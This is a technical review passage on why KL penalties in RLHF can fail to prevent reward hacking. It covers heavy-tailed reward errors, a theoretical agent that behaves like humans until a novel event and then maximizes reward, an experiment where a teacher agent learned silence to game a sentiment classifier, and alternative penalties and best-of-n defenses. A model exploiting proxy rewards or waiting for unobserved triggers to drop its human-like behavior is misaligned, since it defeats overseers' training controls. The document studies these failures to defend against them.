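They also prove that if the gold reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. In the closed form, independence lets exp(proxy/β) split into one factor for the gold reward and one for the error, so the optimal policy gets the same gold reward as it would with a perfect proxy. Optimizing the error increases the KL but doesn't reduce the gold reward. The argument requires Z to be finite at every β, which fails for exponential tails even though they count as light.

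Independence is essential, and Kwa and colleagues say that real rewards seem to violate it. They give an example in which the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero except where the gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and there it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward. But a very high proxy score almost always comes from the error, so selecting for high scores never brings the average gold reward above 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a high total is likelier at the upper edge of the band.)

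Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only the responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which has the same weakness. When the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of those responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises, because an extreme proxy score then almost always comes from an extreme error.

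### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous, but Llama's text is a more realistic reference.

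Sampling can't reveal a tail that begins with responses rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, using a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a probability of about exp(−1,340) under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and would gain less than 0.03 in reward.

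The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out an exploit that needs less KL divergence. Light-tailed scores are also only indirect evidence about the errors, because heavy tails in error and quality could cancel, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. If reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy-tailed errors must explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality depend on each other, because text that exploits a reward model tends to be bad.

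Even if some policy can exploit the reward with only a small KL divergence from the reference policy, training may never find it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, since the theorem shows only that such policies exist.

### Finite sets of responses

Strictly speaking, no real reward model is heavy-tailed, because a cap on response length keeps Z finite, so π* exists at every β. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

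The optimal policy π* can still hack the reward. Suppose ordinary responses score 0, and one faulty response has a proxy score of R and a reference probability of p. Then π* gives the faulty response a probability of at least one half once β is below about R/ln(1/p). If R is a million and p is one in a trillion, this happens for any β below about 36,000.

The score does not have to be extreme. At β = 0.1, with rewards measured in standard deviations as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, the same one-in-a-trillion response takes over with a score of only 2.8. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found would need a score of about 134. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish that the reference would almost never write, but much less well against bad responses that are only fairly unlikely.

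Limiting the range of the reward helps because it also limits how much π* can raise a response's probability. But clipping can itself make the reward wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

### A reference policy that imitates people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Trainers want a policy that stays close to the behavior of trusted people, but the reference is only a model trained to predict that behavior. This training makes KL(people ‖ π_ref) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π_ref) small, but neither limits KL(π ‖ people). For example, if people never take some action and the model gives it a probability of 1%, KL(people ‖ π_ref) can be as low as 0.01 nats. A policy identical to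 the reference then has zero penalty, but KL(π ‖ people) is infinite.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that averages over every possible computer program, giving more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, another program can behave identically until some event that has never happened, such as a particular headline, and maximize reward from then on. Both programs fit past data equally well, so the predictor must keep giving the second one some weight. If the added instructions take 20 bits, that weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ times the original program's weight.

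An agent that switches to maximizing reward after the event therefore incurs at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of KL divergence, however long it continues. More training data rules out the simplest unprecedented events, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, as the reference. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A classifier rated how positive the student's replies were, and higher ratings earned the agent more reward. The experiment capped the policy's KL divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

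With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Much of the agent's KL came at the start. After that, silence was the natural continuation and added almost no KL. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the unmodified model the better teacher 88.7% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 84.7% against the 10-nat agent. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that trainers should watch the total KL rather than the average per token.

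The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and unlike a human teacher's behavior, but the theorem requires behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward, and silence was simple for other reasons. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that if the KL penalty can fail when the predictor reasons very carefully, it may also fail as real systems become more careful.

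A trainer could set a much tighter KL limit. If a bad behavior has probability exp(−20) under the reference policy, a policy limited to 1 nat can show it in about 6% of episodes, while a policy limited to 20 nats can show it in every episode. A 6% rate may be acceptable if the behavior is a teacher being rude, but not if it is catastrophic.

Replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event, would not help either. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. KL at least rules out anything that has zero probability under the reference.

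They propose changing the reference. They keep every predictor that remains plausible given the data and assign each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If these predictors include the true model of the trusted people, this pessimistic reference never gives an action more probability than those people would, so any policy within b nats of the reference is also within b nats of the people.

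The lowest probabilities generally add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. This probability shrinks over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference for a language model, and the reference could also prevent useful behavior that goes beyond what people do.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

Other researchers keep the reference policy but replace KL with another divergence, such as chi-squared. Under π, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref), while the chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_ref, minus 1. If π puts 0.1% of its probability on responses that have a total probability of one in a trillion under π_ref, their ratio is a billion. This adds about 0.02 to the KL divergence and about a million to the chi-squared divergence.

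With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, 1 + ( r(x,y) − c )/β }

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. When no response reaches zero, c is the reference's average reward. The ratio π/π_ref thus grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. For a reward range of R, it is at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and 22,026.

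Suppose half of the reference's responses have a gold reward of 1 and half 0, and the proxy scores them correctly. One more response, with a probability of one in a million, has a gold reward of 0 but a proxy score of 20. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.999. The table gives the optimal policies at β = 1, including the one for the reversed KL divergence discussed earlier.

| Penalty | Ratio π/π_ref at the optimum | Probability of the faulty response | Gold reward |
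|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | exp(r/β)/Z | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | β/(C − r) | 0.949 | 0.03 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence | 1 + (r − c)/β | 0.00002 | 0.75 |

The coefficients aren't directly comparable across penalties, but the usual KL penalty does worse than the chi-squared penalty even at its best coefficient. Its highest gold reward is 0.61, at β of about 2, while the chi-squared penalty reaches 1.00 at β = 0.5.

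Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a general guarantee for a proxy whose correlation with the gold reward is ρ under the reference. Measured in standard deviations under the reference, the gain in gold reward is at least

( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · chi-squared divergence ) )/ρ

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 4, the gold reward must rise by at least 1. The closed form gives the optimal policy's exact gain in gold reward when no response's probability reaches zero. The gain is the covariance of the proxy and the gold reward under the reference, divided by β, so it is positive whenever the two rewards are positively correlated.

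The chi-squared penalty also holds back rare good responses. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 96% of the time under the KL penalty and 1.1% of the time under the chi-squared penalty.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, adapt the chi-squared penalty to DPO. The chi-squared optimum can set probabilities to zero, which breaks the inversion that DPO relies on, so they combine the chi-squared and KL penalties. Their loss replaces DPO's log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They prove that with n comparisons, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of any given policy's by at most an amount that scales with √(C/n), where C is the given policy's average probability ratio to π_ref over its own responses. DPO's guarantee depends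 on the worst-covered policy in the class. Their proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and a network that can represent the optimum.

They illustrate the difference using four actions and n comparisons. The reference policy puts probability 1/2 on a safe action with reward 0.5, 1/(2n) on a good action with reward 1, 1/(2n) on a bad action with reward 0, and the rest on another action with reward 0. For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither the good action nor the bad one appears in the data. A reward model that mixes up the two then fits the data as well as the correct one.

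With n = 100, β = 0.1 and the confused reward model, the KL-optimal policy takes the bad action 60% of the time and earns 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.255. The chi-squared-optimal policy takes it 3% of the time and earns 0.48. Raising β increases what the KL-optimal policy earns to at most 0.42.

The chi-squared penalty has a smaller advantage over the KL penalty in experiments with language models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger "gold" reward model. They reported the median of five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Both penalties prevented the drop in gold reward, but the researchers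 used that reward to choose the coefficients, which isn't possible in real training.

For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose led to very different glucose levels. Penalizing differences between the trained and reference policies' actions gave scores (in thousands) of about −73 to −75, no better than the reference's −72.6. Penalizing differences in how often the two policies reached each combination of state and action gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a model that writes a single response.

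### Reversing the divergence

The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is a poor defense against rare exploits, as the table shows. It averages over the reference's responses, so it penalizes a policy for dropping ordinary responses but hardly at all for adding strange ones. When the faulty response's score R is well above β and ordinary scores are close to 0, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of about 1 − β/R, however rare it was under the reference. The divergence stays finite even if the reference gives the response zero probability.

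Its advantage is that it preserves variety. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the worst response keeps a probability of 0.058, compared with 0.0001 under the usual penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves learning guarantees for this divergence, but it assumes that rewards are bounded and that the ratio π/π_ref is limited for every policy close to the reference. A rare exploit can make that ratio very large, about 950,000 in the table's example.

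### Hedged and pessimistic best-of-n

Best-of-n is vulnerable to the same reward hacking, and one simple precaution is to choose the right n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses responses with both proxy and gold scores to find the best n for best-of-n, or the best temperature for soft best-of-n. HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as n grows, the average gold reward either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once.

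The theorem is too general, since it covers every bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for the lower half of responses by proxy score, 1 from the 50th to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th and 1 above that. The average gold reward then rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.92 at n = 5, falls to 0.06 at n = 500 and rises again to almost 1 at n = 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if the gold reward rises and then falls as the proxy rank increases. HedgeTune needs gold scores, which are usually scarce.

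Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error tends to be large on responses unlike its training responses, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward before choosing the best response. Unlike averaging several reward models, this requires only one.

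The method was tested with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus prediction error | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
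| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so it is encouraging that it also helped on the other two benchmarks. But on those benchmarks, choosing the response with the smallest prediction error worked best, and using the reward model as well made the choices worse. The improvement there came from avoiding unusual responses.

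A KL penalty could not have distinguished these three methods. By the best-of-n formula, each has a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats from the reference at n = 512, yet their accuracy on BigBench-Hard ranges from 1.7% to 22.1%.
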